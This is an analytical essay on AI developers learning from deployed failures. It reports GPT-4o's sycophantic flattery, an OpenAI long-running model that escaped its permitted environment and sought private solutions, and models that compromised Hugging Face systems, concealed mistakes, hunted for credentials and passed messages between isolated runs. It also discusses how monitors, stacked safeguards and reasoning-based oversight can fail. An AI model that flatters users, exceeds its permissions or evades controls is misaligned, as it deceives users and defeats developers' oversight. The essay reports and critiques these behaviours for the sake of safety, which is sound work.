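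OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the sycophancy. Besides the ratings, the update added fresher data and made better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update then passed nearly every check. It did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and launched the update.

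The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, researchers there were studying related problems, and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-wrote the company's 2022 account of GPT-3, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI learned little from the release about what sycophancy was, but gave the problem higher priority because of it.

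OpenAI's new launch rules are the clearest case of reliability becoming a formal safety criterion. The company had tracked hallucination and deception mainly to measure progress. It now promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment and user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. One of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This use had not been a primary focus, but it would now become a larger part of the company's safety work.

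Outsiders can't easily judge how much the promise constrains OpenAI, because it lets people block a launch on qualitative grounds but doesn't require them to. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did worse than their predecessor at admitting obstacles. OpenAI released them anyway, with extra instructions for its own coding agent.

### OpenAI's long-running model

By 2026, OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring. OpenAI's existing tests had shown no cause for concern, but they were designed for shorter tasks.

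OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what those tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-horizon model often kept trying. In one exercise, it had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only on OpenAI's internal chat. The exercise's public rules were to post results on a public website, and the model followed those instead, going outside its permitted environment to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited the work. On another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

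OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to retain them. A new monitor reviews the whole session and can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

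With the last change, OpenAI began checking where a whole sequence of actions was leading, as well as whether each action was allowed. Many safeguards for AI agents judge one action at a time, blocking some and asking permission for others. But over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together lead to something its user would not have approved.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that all those they missed were of low severity. The replays tested the kind of failure that had shaped the safeguards, so they show much less about new kinds of failure. In the several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

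By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was changing how it trained models, whereas what it learned in the earlier cases had changed how it released them. In July, it disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their intended controls, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached limited private data. In August, Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Alex Heath, who had been told by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused the training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. Its later safety work includes stronger isolation for the environments in which it trains and tests models.

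Deployment may not have been the only way to learn this. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

### Anthropic's interpretability research

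Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

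Several of Lindsey's reasons come from experience with models in use. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, which may not be clear from its output alone. Anthropic had also published a report in October on unintended actions it had seen in evaluations and in its own use of Claude, according to its *Alignment* page.

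Another reason is that as models become more capable, their writing may reveal less about how they reason. Developers monitor models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors that read only text will catch less, and developers will need tools that inspect the model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

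The old research programme had also struggled to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. That was well before the incidents of summer 2026, and Lindsey dates Anthropic's shift to "the past year". The incidents probably explain why Anthropic's team now spends so much effort on monitoring and investigation, but they explain less of why it stopped making a full explanation of models its main goal.

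### What developers have to report

If a company learns from its own incidents without telling anyone, its competitors may repeat them. Two American state laws require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report such incidents.

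These duties cover very few failures. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or tampering with or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
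- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside tests meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Ordinary unreliability falls far short of a reportable incident. An agent could send refunds to the wrong people every day for a year without causing one, and the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS wouldn't qualify. The GPT-4o update almost certainly wouldn't either. OpenAI's long-running model comes closer, because it got around OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI says the model was open about what it was doing in one of the two cases, and a lawyer could argue that neither case materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York's legislators revised their act to follow California's closely, so it probably has much the same gaps.

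Even a reportable incident may not become public knowledge. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. The office is to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. The public may therefore learn that an incident happened, but not enough about it to prevent another.

Disclosure is still voluntary for most failures. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI admitted neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident. OpenAI had considered one earlier episode another instance of misalignment it had already documented, and hadn't disclosed it separately. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission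 to use, put files on the public internet and exchanged messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other companies can take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. The six-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but the 12-day deadline is slightly longer once weekends are counted. Both deadlines cover less serious failures than the law does, though OpenAI decides what to publish and faces no fine for missing a deadline. The deadlines also exclude the time before somebody flags a case. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest of the six incidents dated from October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed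 it.

### Failures that are rare, hidden or slow

Learning from deployment works best for failures that happen often and that people recognise. The expected number of reports is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and by the share of failures that somebody notices and reports. For example, an airline might test an AI agent on 10,000 refund requests. If the agent pays the wrong amount 1% of the time and half of those customers complain, the airline gets about 50 reports. If it leaks another passenger's address once in 10,000 requests and one victim in a hundred finds out and reports it, the airline would need about a million requests to expect a single report.

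Delayed harm is even harder to detect. Early use and feedback led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, but a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may give it a thumbs-up every day for months.

Some failures are discovered only because the model doesn't hide them. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's long-running model was getting out of its restricted environment mostly to announce that it had finished its work. He says this only seems like good news, because models may also get out for other reasons that nobody hears about.

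Developers can also look for problems without waiting for complaints. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then check whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused the change, and group the results into common themes. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain behaviour that goes against the Model Spec. This method can find problems that nobody reported or thought to look for. It would probably miss much of the sycophancy of April 2025, though, because flattery tends to put people in a better mood.

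Monitoring agents' actions is another way to catch unreported failures. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check for customers' agents that reviews a model's reasoning and actions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and that can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the check can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Because it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step first, a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring methods are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

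### Who pays for the lesson

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when the GPT-4o update went out, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had given seriously harmful encouragement to one user in 10,000, it would have affected 50,000 people. Users hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and OpenAI hadn't told them in advance that the model was changing. The company learned something valuable from an update that harmed some of its users.

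Smaller and voluntary releases are a partial answer. The early phase for volunteers that OpenAI promised after GPT-4o would let people choose whether to take the risk, and internal use puts most of it on the company's own staff. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed releases than with open ones, because it has better options if something goes wrong. But an agent with internet access can harm people who aren't using it, and a developer can't easily limit their losses the way an airline can cap its own in a refund trial. An OpenAI evaluation harmed Hugging Face, and another of OpenAI's follow-up reports concerns unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites.

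A company is likely to first fix the faults that drive customers away. Frequent crashes will lose an agent subscribers within weeks, but it may gain them while weakening people's judgment without their noticing. The GPT-4o trial suggests that the market may not correct harm of this kind, since users' approval both helped cause the fault and persuaded OpenAI to release the model. Mowshowitz regards iterative deployment as primarily a business decision at every AI company. He accepts that safety currently favors it too, but calls that essentially a coincidence.

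OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against the most cynical version of this. It paused a model that was useful to its own researchers, interrupted the training of its next product, and disclosed incidents that no customer had complained about. But it did much of this after a serious breach at another company, with regulators watching, so the pauses don't show what it would do about a fault that nobody outside could discover.

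In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit rather than try to change these companies from within. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how much influence those staff have over how a company responds to incidents. Testers of the GPT-4o update noticed that something was off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. However, OpenAI's reporting framework starts with an employee flagging a case, so fewer cases will be reported if the people most inclined to flag them have left.

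### Failures that allow no second attempt

The loop assumes that the developer can still respond after an incident. OpenAI could return everyone to the old GPT-4o in a day. It couldn't have done that with a model whose weights anyone could download, and it can't make research secret again after its own model has published it. A sufficiently capable model might also prevent its developer from switching it off. Mowshowitz argues that when a developer is very unsure whether a model is safe, it makes little sense to release it to find out, especially if the release can't be undone.

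He also doubts that lessons from earlier models will keep applying to later ones. He thinks progress has already included several jumps, such as GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, and that existing safety methods may stop working at a later one. The same jump could make failures far more dangerous. Experience with many harmless models would then be falsely reassuring, just as 500 clean test runs are when the next request is of a kind that was never tested.

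OpenAI stacks several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If four independent safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous actions, one in 10,000 would get through. Mowshowitz objects that the abilities that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others too. If all four missed the same actions, one in ten would get through. He counts the extra layers as perhaps one more chance to catch a problem, but he thinks they are worth having, especially against misuse and accidents in which the model isn't working against its developer.

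The two sides are closer on what to do than these arguments suggest. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. It says it would then probably test the model in secure settings, and might limit it to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can be great if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI has now stopped twice in one year, once pausing Astra's training for two weeks. Both times it stopped because of something it had already seen a model do, and stopping on that basis can't prevent a failure that does its full damage the first time.
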